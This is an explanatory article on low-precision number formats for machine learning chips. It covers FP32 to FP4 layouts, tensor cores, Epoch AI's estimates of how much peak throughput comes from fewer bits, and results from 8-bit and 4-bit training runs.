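# Epoch AI on lower-precision number formats and the throughput of machine learning hardware

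## Number formats and why fewer bits make chips faster

Machine learning runs on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which do more arithmetic per second when each number takes up fewer bits. *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) examines how fast these chips have improved and how much of the improvement comes from using fewer bits per number. It was published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI models, the chips that run them and the computing power used in training. Epoch found that chip speed in the older 32-bit format, FP32, doubled about every 2.3 years, and estimated that moving to a 16-bit format on newer circuits brings a further gain of roughly tenfold. The tenfold figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much accuracy a smaller format loses and which parts of a chip provide the extra speed.

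Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is matrix multiplication. Each layer multiplies its inputs, called activations, by a large table of learned parameters, called weights. Training adds a backward pass that computes gradients, which measure how much the network's error would change with a small change in each weight. *Neural Network Quantization & Number Formats From First Principles* (Patel, 2024) gives an example from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, in which a matrix of 2,048 by 12,288 numbers is multiplied by another of 12,288 by 49,152. This takes about 1.2 trillion multiplications and nearly as many additions.

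### Range and spacing

A number format is a fixed layout of bits for storing a number. Floating-point formats, whose names begin with FP or BF, are scientific notation in base two. One bit holds the sign, a group of bits called the exponent holds the power of two, and the remaining bits, the mantissa, hold the digits after a leading 1. With S, E and M for the contents of the three fields and m for the number of mantissa bits, the value is

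(−1)^S × 2^(E − bias) × (1 + M / 2^m)

where the bias is a constant of the format that makes negative powers possible. A slightly different rule covers the "subnormal" values closest to zero, which reach a little further down with fewer significant digits.

A format's exponent bits set its range, and its mantissa bits set how closely its values are spaced. A 10-bit mantissa divides the interval from 1 to 2 into 1,024 steps, the interval from 2 to 4 into another 1,024, and so on, so the gaps grow in proportion to the numbers. INT8, an 8-bit integer format, has no exponent, so its 256 values are evenly spaced.

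| Format | Sign + exponent + mantissa bits | Largest value | Smallest positive normal value | Gap between 1 and the next value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1 + 8 + 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 0.00000012 |
| TF32 | 1 + 8 + 10 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 0.001 |
| FP16 | 1 + 5 + 10 | 65,504 | 0.00006 | 0.001 |
| BF16 | 1 + 8 + 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 0.008 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 1 + 5 + 2 | 57,344 | 0.00006 | 0.25 |
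| FP8 (E4M3) | 1 + 4 + 3 | 448 | 0.016 | 0.125 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 1 + 2 + 1 | 6 | 1 | 0.5 |
| INT8 | 8-bit signed integer | 127 | 1 | 1 |

FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits but divide them differently. Vasilev (2026) points out in *Golden Ruler* that BF16 is the upper half of an FP32 number, so it has FP32's range with much coarser spacing between values. FP16 has finer spacing than BF16 but a far narrower range. Nvidia's TF32 format combines the range of FP32 with the spacing of FP16. It uses 19 bits inside the multiplying circuits, but the number is still stored in memory as an ordinary 32-bit value.

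FP8 has two variants because different parts of training have different requirements. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022) recommends E4M3 for weights and activations and E5M2, which has a wider range, for gradients. Because eight bits provide so few codes, the paper also drops E4M3's code for infinity and reuses most of the bit patterns that floating-point formats normally reserve for special values. This raises E4M3's largest value from 240 to 448.

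### What a number loses in a smaller format

The entries below are three numbers rounded to the nearest value in each format. They illustrate the different ways a format can fail.

| Original | FP16 | BF16 | FP8 (E4M3) | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09998 | 0.1001 | 0.1016 | 0 |
| 70,000 | infinity | 70,144 | 448 or "not a number" | 6 |
| 0.00000001 | 0 | 0.00000001001 | 0 | 0 |

The first row mainly shows rounding. In E4M3, three mantissa bits divide the range from 2⁻⁴ to 2⁻³, which contains 0.1, into eight steps. The nearest available value is 2⁻⁴ × (1 + 5/8), or 0.1015625, an error of about 1.6%. The second row shows overflow, where the number exceeds the largest value available. The result then depends on the format's rules. *OCP 8-bit Floating Point Specification (OFP8)* (Micikevicius, Oberman and colleagues, 2023) requires chips to offer both a mode that caps the result at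 448 and a mode that returns an error code. The last row shows underflow, where a small number becomes zero. BF16's eight exponent bits allow it to represent all three numbers with errors of about 0.2% or less.

A scale factor prevents much of this damage. Before rounding a group of numbers, software multiplies them all by a common factor that brings the largest near the top of the format's range, then undoes the multiplication after the arithmetic. For FP8, one factor per tensor (an array of numbers, such as the weights of one layer) is usually enough. According to *Microscaling Data Formats for Deep Learning* (Rouhani, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), this is too coarse for formats below eight bits. The industry standard for these formats, *OCP Microscaling Formats (MX) Specification* (Rouhani, Garegrat and colleagues, 2023), gives every block of 32 numbers its own scale, always a power of two.

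When each number has its own scale, FP4 stores 0.1 as 0.09375 and 70,000 as 65,536, which are rough but usable. If all three example numbers share a block, however, the scale has to suit 70,000, and the two small ones become zero again. The largest FP4 value is only 12 times the smallest nonzero one, so numbers that share a scale should be of roughly the same magnitude, as *Training LLMs with MXFP4* (2025) notes. Patel observes that neighbouring values in a network usually are, and that when one value is much larger than its neighbours, the neighbours hardly affect the sum anyway.

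Storing an 8-bit scale for every 32 numbers adds a quarter of a bit to each, so this version of FP4 uses 4.25 bits per value. Nvidia's variant, NVFP4, shares a finer scale among 16 numbers and uses 4.5 bits per value, according to *MXCode* (2026).

### Mixed-precision training

Training is more sensitive to low precision than running a finished model, because it adds very small corrections to much larger weights. In FP16, a correction can be lost once the weight is about 2,048 times as large. In *Mixed Precision Training* (2017), Narang, Diamos and colleagues solved this by doing most multiplications in a low-precision format and keeping sensitive values in a higher one. They kept a master copy of the weights in FP32, made a new FP16 copy from it for every step, and added up products in FP32. They also multiplied the loss, the measure of error from which all gradients are computed, by a constant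 so that small gradients would not become zero in FP16. Without the master copy, a Mandarin speech model had an 80% relative loss of accuracy. An object detector failed to train without loss scaling, but a factor of 8 was enough to fix this. BF16 has the same range as FP32, so it doesn't need loss scaling, as the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) classifies mixed FP16 runs as FP16 because most of their computation happens at the lower precision.

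### Where the speed comes from

Long multiplication of two n-digit numbers takes n rows of n digits, so the work grows with the square of n, as Patel explains, while the work of addition grows only in proportion to n. A floating-point multiplier multiplies only the mantissas, including their leading 1s, and adds the exponents. Counting the leading 1, the mantissa has 24 binary digits in FP32, 11 in FP16 and 4 in E4M3, so by the square rule multiplication takes 576, 121 and 16 units of work. Smaller multipliers use less chip area and energy, and a designer can fit more of them on the same chip.

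The saving on the whole circuit is smaller than those figures suggest. Each product is added to a running total, which must stay wide to remain accurate, and floating-point addition needs extra circuitry to align the exponents. At eight bits and below, the adder accounts for a growing share of the circuit's area and energy use. This is also why two formats of equal width can differ in efficiency. *FP8 versus INT8 for efficient deep learning inference* (2023) reports that FP8 is at least 50% less efficient than INT8 in area and energy use on dedicated hardware.

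A 16-bit number also takes up half as many bytes as a 32-bit one, so the same memory connection delivers twice as many numbers per second, and twice as many fit on the chip. For workloads that spend their time waiting for data, this can matter more than faster arithmetic. TF32 does not provide this benefit, since the chip still stores and moves 32-bit values.

Tensor cores are circuits built only for multiplying matrices. Other makers have their own names for equivalent units. An ordinary arithmetic unit needs an instruction and new inputs for each multiplication and addition, whereas a tensor core multiplies two small matrices in one operation. On Nvidia's V100, a data-centre GPU from 2017, the matrices are 4 by 4, according to a comparison in *Numerical behavior of NVIDIA tensor cores*. The 32 input numbers are therefore enough for 64 multiplications, with each number used in four of them.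 In the second generation of Google's TPU, its own machine learning chip, the matrices are 128 by 128 and each number is used in 128 multiplications. Spreading the overhead of handling instructions and moving data over more multiplications leaves more of the chip's area and power for arithmetic.

None of this depends on the number of bits, and the two causes are easy to confuse because manufacturers introduced tensor cores and low-precision formats together. The cleanest evidence for separating them is a comparison at constant width. Dongarra, Gunnels and colleagues (2024), in *Hardware Trends Impacting Floating-Point Computations In Scientific Applications*, list the FP16 speed of four Nvidia generations with and without tensor cores, in trillions of operations per second:

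| Chip | FP16, ordinary units | FP16, tensor cores | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 31.4 | 125 | 4.0 |
| A100 | 78 | 312 | 4.0 |
| H200 | 134 | 989 | 7.4 |
| B200 | 80 | 2,250 | 28 |

Every number in a row has 16 bits, so the ratio comes entirely from the type of circuit. The jump to 28 also reflects a choice about how to allocate silicon, since the B200's ordinary units are slower than the H200's. Epoch AI also lists causes other than bit width, including new matrix instructions, hardware data compression and the removal of surplus data buffers.

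As a rule of thumb, halving the bits roughly doubles the operations per second among formats that all run on tensor cores. Epoch AI's table of chips lists the H100, Nvidia's 2022 flagship, at about 490 trillion operations per second in TF32, 990 trillion in 16-bit formats and 2,000 trillion in INT8. TF32 and FP16 have mantissas of equal length and need multipliers of the same size, so TF32 is probably half as fast mainly because each number takes up 32 bits on its way to the circuit.

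The rule describes what designers have usually chosen to build, and some chips don't follow it. Google's TPU v4 and AMD's MI250X are no faster in INT8 than in 16-bit formats. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, from 2025, runs INT8 at about a fifteenth of its 16-bit speed.

### Peak and achieved throughput

All of these speeds are peak throughput, the most operations per second that a chip can do according to its specification sheet. Some sheets give both a dense figure, for ordinary matrices, and a sparse figure, which is twice as high but applies only when two of every four neighbouring values are zero, a pattern that lets the tensor core skip half the work. Stosic's *Training Neural Networks with Tensor Cores* lists Nvidia's tensor cores as 8 to 16 times faster than ordinary FP32 arithmetic, and up to 32 times faster with sparsity. Comparing a sparse figure for one format with a dense figure for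 a slower one doubles the apparent speedup. This may have happened on Epoch's data page, where the text says the H100 is 59 times faster in INT8 than in FP32, but the speeds in the table below it give a ratio of 30.

Real workloads fall well short of either figure. Epoch AI's 2023 report cites a utilization, or share of peak throughput achieved, of 20% to 70% for training. For an H100 in a 16-bit format, that is about 200 to 700 trillion operations per second out of a possible 990. Power is one limit, and Patel notes that the H100 reaches it before it reaches its theoretical peak speed. Memory bandwidth is another. According to figures from Dongarra and colleagues, FP16 tensor-core speed rose 18-fold between the V100 and the B200 while memory bandwidth rose about 9-fold, so the B200 can move only about half as many bytes per operation as the V100.

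The gap between advertised and measured speed also affects comparisons between formats. Nvidia advertised the A100 in TF32 as ten times faster than the V100 in FP32, but then reported speedups of 2 to 6 times on actual training workloads. Nvidia says this is because TF32 speeds up only matrix multiplications and convolutions and doesn't reduce memory traffic. Switching from TF32 to FP16, which halves that traffic, made training up to twice as fast again.

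Epoch still uses peak figures because they set an upper bound on performance and are the only measure available on a common basis across manufacturers and chip generations. Its speedups therefore compare chips' theoretical performance.

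## What Epoch measured and how large the gains are

Epoch AI's 2023 report uses two datasets of chips. The main one covers 47 machine learning accelerators from 2010 to 2023, including Nvidia GPUs and Google TPUs, that researchers had used in notable experiments. The other covers 1,948 GPUs from 2006 to 2021, few of them common in machine learning. The speeds are peak figures for dense computation, which manufacturers often calculate by multiplying the number of cores, the clock speed and the operations per core per clock cycle, without timing a workload.

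The 2.3-year doubling time for FP32 is based on fairly good data. Forty-five of the 47 accelerators have an FP32 figure, and the 90% range for the doubling time is 2.1 to 2.6 years, which Epoch calculated by refitting the trend to 1,000 random resamples of the chips. The general GPUs improved at almost the same rate from a lower starting level.

FP32 speed is a poor guide to a chip's value for machine learning. Epoch found that AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX offered the most FP32 operations per dollar, but Nvidia's RTX 4090 offered about ten times as many operations per dollar when using INT4, a 4-bit integer format.

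Epoch had much less data on low-precision formats. It had tensor-core figures for seven chips in TF32 and eight in 16-bit formats, and INT8 figures for ten. It considered these too few to estimate growth rates, so it compared formats on the same chip instead.

### Two ways to measure the gain

A same-chip speedup is a chip's peak throughput in one format divided by its own FP32 peak. This cancels out differences between chips in size and manufacturing process. Epoch AI left out GPUs whose lower-precision peak was no higher than their higher-precision one, since these lack dedicated support. The averages therefore cover only chips designed for the formats and are higher than an average over all chips would be. The report's summary rounds the tensor-FP16 gain to "roughly 10x", while its conclusion gives 8x and calls the estimate very speculative.

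Epoch AI later used a different method, with a database that has since grown to more than 180 accelerators. For each number format, it fitted a trend line of the logarithm of speed against release date, then measured the average gap between that line and the FP32 line from about 2016 onwards.

| Format | Average same-chip speedup (2023) | Gap between trend lines (later) | H100 alone | Same-chip average in years of FP32 progress |
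|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF32 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 5.3 |
| Tensor-FP16 | 8 | 11 | 15 | 6.9 |
| Tensor-INT8 | 13 | 13 | 30 | 8.5 |
| Tensor-INT4 | 18 | – | – | 9.6 |

The last column shows how many years FP32 speed would take to rise by the same factor, calculated as 2.3 × log₂(speedup). Epoch's report gives a range of 3 to 9 years. The upper end roughly matches the table, but 3 years corresponds to a speedup of only about 2.5, half the smallest average in the table. Some individual chips have speedups that low. For the H100 in INT8, the formula gives 11 years.

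The two methods give different results because the trend lines compare different groups of chips. The FP32 line includes many older and consumer GPUs without tensor cores. The tensor-FP16 line includes several Google TPUs that have no FP32 figure in the database. The effect is easiest to see in INT8. Most chips that support both formats on tensor cores run INT8 twice as fast as FP16, yet the INT8 trend line is only 1.2 times as high as the tensor-FP16 line. This is partly because the INT8 data include slow chips with no tensor-FP16 entry, such as Huawei's Ascend 310, at 16 trillion operations per second, and Nvidia's P4, at 22 trillion. The P4 came out in 2016, before Nvidia introduced tensor cores, so the "tensor-INT8" line isn't purely a tensor-core line.

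Same-chip speedups avoid this problem, but they vary greatly, which their averages don't show. The ratios below come from the speeds in Epoch AI's current table. The H20 is a slower version of the H100 that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, and the MI300X is AMD's 2023 data-centre chip.

| Chip | FP32 peak (trillion per second) | TF32 speedup | Tensor-FP16 speedup | INT8 speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
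| A100 | 20 | 8 | 16 | 31 |
| H100 | 67 | 7 | 15 | 30 |
| H20 | 44 | 1.7 | 3.4 | 6.8 |
| MI300X | 160 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| B200 | 62 | 18 | 35 | 73 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 80 | 15 | 31 | 2 |

Each step to the right of the TF32 column roughly doubles the speed, except for Blackwell Ultra's INT8 figure. Chips differ most in the first step, from ordinary FP32 arithmetic to TF32 on tensor cores, which increases speed by a factor of 1.7 to 18. An average speedup therefore depends heavily on how designers divided each chip between tensor cores and ordinary units, and on which chips are in the sample.

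### How much of the gain comes from fewer bits

The H100's ordinary units peak at 67 trillion operations per second in FP32, while its tensor cores peak at 495 trillion in TF32. The thirtyfold gain in INT8 therefore combines a 7.4-fold gain from moving to tensor cores, a doubling from TF32 to FP16, and another doubling from FP16 to INT8.

A reader raised this point in a forum comment on another report, which had attributed a 30x difference to lower precision. The reader argued that a comparison of precisions should use tensor cores on both sides, which gives a ratio of 4, and the reply accepted the correction. Epoch AI similarly cautions in its 2023 report that the H100's speedups are not solely due to smaller formats, because the chip is probably better optimised for them.

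The objection is correct that 30x is too high an estimate of the gain from lower precision alone, but 4x may be too low. TF32 keeps only 10 of FP32's 23 mantissa bits, so moving from FP32 to TF32 already makes the multipliers much smaller. Nvidia's tensor cores have no full FP32 mode that would isolate this effect.

Epoch AI also lists FP16 speeds for ordinary units, so the gain can also be broken down by reducing the bits to FP16 before switching to tensor cores. On the H100, going from FP32 to FP16 on ordinary units doubles the speed to 134 trillion operations per second, moving to tensor cores multiplies it by 7.4, and INT8 doubles it again. The split is the same as before, with 4x from fewer bits and 7.4x from tensor cores.

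On the A100, the total gain is about 32x, but how it divides between fewer bits and tensor cores depends on the intermediate format used in the comparison. The chip's ordinary units run FP16 four times as fast as FP32, so a comparison through FP16 on those units attributes 8x to fewer bits and 4x to tensor cores. A comparison through TF32 attributes 4x to fewer bits and 8x to tensor cores, and neither division is more correct.

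Narrower numbers and tensor cores also reinforce each other. According to Nvidia's specifications, tensor cores only double the H100's speed in the 64-bit format FP64, from 34 to 67 trillion operations per second, but increase its FP16 speed 7.4 times. Energy use may explain the difference. Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, estimates that a half-precision multiply-and-add takes 1.5 picojoules, while fetching and decoding the instruction and fetching its inputs take 30. A tensor-core instruction does 110 picojoules' worth of arithmetic for the same overhead. A 64-bit multiplication itself uses much more energy, so overhead is a smaller share of the total and there is proportionally less to save. Part of the gain therefore requires both narrow numbers and tensor cores, and can't be properly divided between them.

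Nvidia has published its own division. Merritt, in *Heeding Huang's Law*, reports that Bill Dally, the company's chief scientist, broke down a 1,000-fold rise in the inference speed of single GPUs over a decade:

- 16x from simpler number formats
- 12.5x from complex instructions, which include those for tensor cores
- 2.5x from better manufacturing processes
- 2x from sparsity

The 16x is four times the H100's gain from fewer bits, but the two figures measure different things. Dally's series starts with the K20X, a 2012 GPU that did 3.9 trillion FP32 operations per second, and ends with the H100's sparse 8-bit figure of about 4,000 trillion. FP32 speed alone rose 17-fold between those two chips. Manufacturing accounts for only 2.5x in the breakdown, so the factors for formats and instructions must include some of this general progress. The factors are a reasonable account of what a decade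 of engineering contributed, but they don't predict how much a user would gain by changing the format on a given chip.

Sparsity also explains the 59x on Epoch AI's data page. Nvidia's specifications list 3,958 trillion operations per second in INT8 and 67 trillion in FP32, a ratio of 59. A later Nvidia comparison of chip generations gives about 2,000 trillion dense and 4,000 trillion sparse for the H100 generation in FP8, which has the same peak as INT8, so the 3,958 is the sparse figure. FP32 has no sparse figure, so the like-for-like comparison uses the dense INT8 figure and gives 30x.

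### Growth with the format held constant

Epoch AI holds the number format constant to separate general progress in chips, which continues from year to year, from the one-time gain in speed that comes from changing formats. It finds that speed in 16-bit floating-point operations rose by 36% a year, or doubled every 2.3 years.

In the data for this fixed-format trend, the column for ordinary FP16 arithmetic repeats the tensor-core value for several recent chips. It lists the B200 at 2,200 trillion operations per second, although Dongarra and colleagues give 80 trillion for the chip's ordinary units. If Epoch fitted the trend to this column, these entries would make it steeper. The trend still looks plausible for Nvidia's main data-centre chips up to 2022. Their ordinary FP16 speed rose from 21 trillion operations per second on the P100 in 2016 to 134 trillion on the H100, doubling about every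 2.4 years.

In an announcement of the hardware database, Epoch AI put growth in "the raw number of operations per second" at only about 20% a year, which would mean a doubling every 3.8 years. This figure is harder to reconcile with the rest, and the announcement does not specify a number format. The 36% figure is better supported, since it agrees with the FP32 trend from 2023.

Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, argue that tensor operations belong in the same series as ordinary ones because they are part of the progress that users of these chips receive. Counted this way, the FP16 speed of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs doubled every 1.43 years and their FP32 speed every 1.67 years. The FP16 rate equals about 62% a year, 26 percentage points above Epoch's figure. Some of the difference may come from the choice of chips,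 since Epoch includes other manufacturers and consumer GPUs.

The combined series is more useful for describing what buyers got between the mid-2000s and 2025, but riskier for forecasting. The introduction of tensor cores was a single step, and a growth rate that includes it can continue only if designers find further steps of similar size. Del Sozzo and colleagues make much the same complaint about Nvidia's 1,000-fold series, saying that mixing formats of different widths nearly doubles the estimate of progress.

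### What "about half" means

According to Epoch AI, tensor cores and low-precision formats account for about half of the overall improvement since their introduction. Because the gains multiply, "half" makes sense only on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts equally. From 2016 to 2025, progress within a fixed format made chips 15 times as fast, which is 3.9 doublings. The trend-line gap of 13x for tensor-INT8 adds 3.7 doublings. Together, the two gains make chips nearly 200 times as fast, and tensor cores and low-precision formats contribute 49% of the doublings. If tensor-FP16's 11x gap is used instead, their share is 47%.

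The share of throughput doublings that comes from lower-precision formats depends on the length of the period. If the trend lines are parallel, the gap between formats stays at 13x while general progress accumulates. The formats would then account for almost 80% of the doublings after the first 2.3 years, but less than 40% by 2030.

Epoch's method assumes that the lines are close to parallel, which Epoch says appears to have held so far. It has not held for Nvidia's flagship chips. Between the V100 in 2017 and the B200 in 2024, tensor-FP16 speed rose 18-fold, doubling every 1.6 years, while FP32 speed rose only fourfold, doubling every 3.4 years. As a result, the tensor-FP16 speedup over FP32 grew from 8x to about 35x. The B200's INT8 speed is about 400 times the P100's FP32 speed, and the B200's 73x speedup from FP32 to INT8 accounts for roughly 70% of the doublings in that gain.

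Epoch acknowledges that its estimates will be less accurate if flagship chips follow different trends from other machine learning hardware. "About half" probably understates how much number formats and tensor cores have contributed to the few leading chips that do a large share of the computing.

### The missing FP8 series

Epoch AI's database has one column for FP16 and BF16 on tensor cores, and separate columns for INT8 and INT4. Combining the two 16-bit formats matters little, since they usually have the same peak throughput. The lack of an FP8 column matters more, because the INT8 figures have to represent all 8-bit arithmetic. This works only while chips run INT8 and FP8 at the same speed, as the H100 does.

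Blackwell Ultra, the B200's successor, is much slower in INT8. Epoch's table lists 4,500 trillion INT8 operations per second for the B200 and 160 trillion for Blackwell Ultra, a 28-fold drop. Nvidia's specifications for a rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra chips also show low INT8 throughput, with 24,000 trillion operations per second for the whole rack, one-thirtieth of the 720,000 trillion listed for FP8. The drop was a design choice. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* reports that the chip gained up to 50% more speed in the 4-bit format NVFP4 in exchange for lower INT8 and FP64 performance.

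Nvidia lists the same dense FP8 peak, 5,000 trillion operations per second, for both Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra. Blackwell Ultra is therefore about 60 times as fast in FP8 as in FP32, but its speedup in Epoch's INT8 column is 2. That low INT8 figure also pulls down the recent end of the INT8 trend line, although FP8 speed did not fall.

The specifications for Rubin, Nvidia's next generation, have no INT8 line. Nvidia lists each Rubin GPU's dense peak as 130 trillion operations per second in FP32, 4,000 trillion in 16-bit formats, 17,500 trillion in FP8 and 35,000 trillion for training in NVFP4. Going from 16 to 8 bits raises the peak 4.4x, more than twice what the usual rule of thumb predicts. Rubin is about 135 times as fast in FP8 as in FP32, but without an FP8 or INT8 entry for it, Epoch's columns for 8-bit and wider formats could show a speedup of at most 31x, the gain from FP32 to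 16-bit formats.

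## How far precision can fall and how quickly training follows

Each new format gives a one-off increase in speed, and formats can't keep shrinking because a number needs at least one bit. An 8-bit format can be halved only three times, to 4, 2 and then 1 bit. If each halving doubles peak throughput, the total gain is 8x. FP32 speed, doubling every 2.3 years, would take about seven years to grow that much. A chip that already runs in 4 bits has only two doublings left, equal to less than five years of FP32 growth.

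The 8x is a guide rather than a strict ceiling, because designers decide how much of a chip to give each format. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (Agrusa, Chang and colleagues at Nvidia, 2025) reports that Blackwell chips run 6-bit formats no faster than 8-bit ones, and that 4-bit formats run twice as fast as 8-bit ones on Blackwell and three times as fast on Blackwell Ultra.

### What low precision costs a model

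Faster arithmetic is useful only if the model still learns. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, gave an early quantitative account of the trade-off. They started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a language model's loss from its number of parameters, N, and the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training data, D:

L = A × N^(−α) + B × D^(−β) + E

The other letters are constants fitted to training runs. Kumar and colleagues found that lowering precision has much the same effect as removing parameters. If the weights, the activations and the stored values that attention layers reuse all have P bits, N in the formula becomes

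N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

where γ measures how sensitive the model is to rounding. The cube is there because each of the three groups of numbers contributes one factor.

To fit the formula, the researchers trained 465 models at precisions from 3 to 16 bits. The models had 30 to 220 million parameters and were trained on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens. The researchers tested the formula's predictions on further runs with up to 1.7 billion parameters.

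They then assumed that training cost is proportional to N × D × P, so halving the bits pays for twice as many parameters. Each parameter is worth less at lower precision, however, and the cost of one effective parameter is proportional to P / (1 − e^(−P/γ))³. The compute budget doesn't appear in this expression, so the best precision is the same for small and large runs. Kumar and colleagues put it at about 7 to 8 bits. Setting γ to 4 reproduces that optimum and gives the following values:

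| Bits | Effective share of parameters | Cost per effective parameter (16 bits = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 95% | 1.00 |
| 8 | 65% | 0.73 |
| 6 | 47% | 0.76 |
| 4 | 25% | 0.94 |
| 3 | 15% | 1.21 |

The cost of an equally good model hardly changes between 8 and 6 bits but rises quickly below that. A 4-bit model needs about four times as many parameters to compensate for rounding, which is why the paper warns that the move to lower precision may have to stop at 4 bits. By this formula, even going from 8 bits to 4 makes an equally good model 28% more expensive, although it doubles the speed of arithmetic.

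If a developer fixes the model's size in advance, the best precision rises with the logarithm of the amount of training data, so a small model trained on a lot of data needs more bits.

Kumar and colleagues found that rounding a model only after training does more damage when the model was trained on more tokens per parameter, and that beyond some point extra training makes the rounded model worse. Models trained in low precision are damaged less by further rounding.

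These results come from small models and fairly simple rounding to integers. The experiments also rounded numbers only in the forward pass, whereas real low-precision training rounds gradients too. The paper calls its trends "suggestive rather than prescriptive".

### Training in 8 and 4 bits

By the end of 2024, the Chinese developer DeepSeek had trained its V3 model in FP8. Agrusa and colleagues drew on DeepSeek's method for their FP8 baseline, which uses a separate scale factor for each 128-by-128 block of weights and for each run of 128 activations or gradients.

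The researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4, a 4-bit format. Its loss stayed within 1% of the FP8 baseline for most of the run, then ended slightly more than 1.5% higher. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the FP8 model 62.62%. The 4-bit model was weaker at coding, averaging 56.7% against 59.5%, a gap the researchers suspect is partly noise.

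Much of the model stayed above 4 bits. The linear layers do most of the matrix multiplication, and about 16% of them, nearly all at the end of the network, stayed in BF16. When every linear layer used FP4, training diverged, meaning the loss rose instead of falling. The attention calculations, embeddings and output layer also used 16 or 32 bits, and the master weights stayed in FP32.

Three techniques made the remaining layers work:

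- **Stochastic rounding of gradients.** FP4 has no value between 2 and 3, so ordinary rounding always turns 2.2 into 2. Stochastic rounding turns it into 3 one time in five, so the average is still 2.2.
- **Random Hadamard transforms.** These mix each group of 16 values, spreading one unusually large value across the group before rounding. Nvidia applied them only when computing weight gradients.
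- **Square scaling blocks for weights.** The backward pass reads the weight matrix in the other direction. Blocks of 16 by 16 ensure that both passes use the same rounded weights.

Removing any of them made the loss worse.

The BF16 layers also reduce the speedup. Suppose every linear layer does the same amount of work, and the whole job takes 1 unit of time in BF16. On a B200-generation chip, the 84% in FP4 takes 0.21 units and the 16% in BF16 takes 0.16, for a total of 0.37. The FP8 baseline, with about 5% of its layers in BF16, takes 0.53. The 4-bit run is about 1.4 times as fast as the baseline, although FP4 has twice the peak throughput of FP8.

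Nvidia has since used the method on much larger models. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a model with 120 billion parameters, about 12 billion of them active for each token, trained on 25 trillion tokens. Some gradients were too small for NVFP4 and became zero. By the end of training, 7% of the parameters had weight gradients of exactly zero. In tests on a smaller model, NVFP4 produced about three times as many zeros as BF16 after 1 trillion tokens, although a BF16 run reached a similar number later in training.

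To see whether higher precision would help, Nvidia switched a copy of the model to an 8-bit format after 19 trillion tokens. The loss improved over the next 1.6 trillion tokens, but no benchmark showed a lasting gain, so Nvidia used the 4-bit method for the final model's entire training run.

The strongest evidence for 4-bit training is in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which describes a model with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active, trained on 20 trillion tokens. Nvidia copied the model after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens and trained each copy in BF16 for another 74 billion tokens. The 4-bit model's loss was on average less than 0.4% higher than the copies'.

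This test may understate how much 4-bit training harms a model, because a short spell in BF16 can't show what training in BF16 from the start would have achieved. The last BF16 copy is also hard to interpret. Its advantage shrank to almost nothing, but the 4-bit run was about to diverge, and the copy diverged in the same way. Rounding at that stage therefore probably didn't cause the divergence, though both versions had already trained on 16 trillion tokens in 4-bit.

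### Whether the 8-bit optimum has held

The idea of an effective parameter count has lasted better than the estimate of 7 to 8 bits. *QuEST* (2025) fitted a similar law with a better rounding method and found that 4 bits gave the best results, slightly better than 3 bits and clearly better than any higher precision. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) still uses an effective parameter count to study models with very low-precision weights.

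Faster 4-bit arithmetic, as well as better rounding, helps explain the shift. Kumar and colleagues assumed that 4-bit arithmetic runs twice as fast as 8-bit arithmetic, but on Blackwell Ultra its peak speed is three times as high. With that change, the same formula implies that 4-bit training takes about 15% less computing time than 8-bit training, even without better rounding.

The answer is less certain for large runs, because Nvidia compared its models at equal numbers of tokens rather than equal cost. One of its experiments gives a rough way to convert differences in loss into extra tokens. An 8-billion-parameter model ended with a loss 1.5% above BF16 in NVFP4 and 2.5% above it in MXFP4, the industry-standard 4-bit format. MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to match NVFP4, so closing a gap of one percentage point took about a third more training. At that rate, the 12-billion-parameter model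 would need roughly 60% more tokens to match its FP8 baseline, which would cancel out a 1.4-fold gain in speed. A gap of 0.4%, as in the largest model, would require only about 13% more tokens.

Four-bit training is therefore probably worthwhile for very large models on the newest chips, but less clearly so for smaller ones. Independent confirmation would help, since Nvidia sells the hardware that benefits. Training below 4 bits has much less support. *QuEST* reports stable training with 1-bit weights and activations, but better results at 4 bits. Going from 8 bits to 1 would allow three more doublings of throughput, but only the first step, to 4 bits, has been shown to work in large training runs.

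DeepSeek has used 4-bit numbers more selectively. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which covers models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters, describes adding FP4 in post-training, the stage that follows the main training on text. It applies FP4 to two parts of the model:

- The expert weights, which take up much of the GPU's memory. Training software rounds them to FP4, then converts them to FP8 for the multiplication. The conversion loses nothing, because FP8's wider range can absorb the scale factors of the small FP4 blocks.
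- Part of the mechanism that selects relevant earlier text. Here the multiplication itself is in FP4.

Current chips multiply FP4 by FP8 no faster than FP8 by FP8. Keeping the expert weights in FP4 helps because the chip has fewer bytes to store and move.

### When memory sets the pace

Memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic, a growing gap known as the memory wall. In its 2023 data on machine learning chips, Epoch AI found that memory capacity doubled about every 4 years and bandwidth about every 4.1. If these trends held for ten years, arithmetic would become 20 times as fast and bandwidth 5.4 times as high.

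Halving the bits per number gives a gain equal to about four years of past growth in bandwidth but only 2.3 years in FP32 throughput. How often the chip reuses each number it fetches determines whether a user benefits from fewer bytes, faster arithmetic or both.

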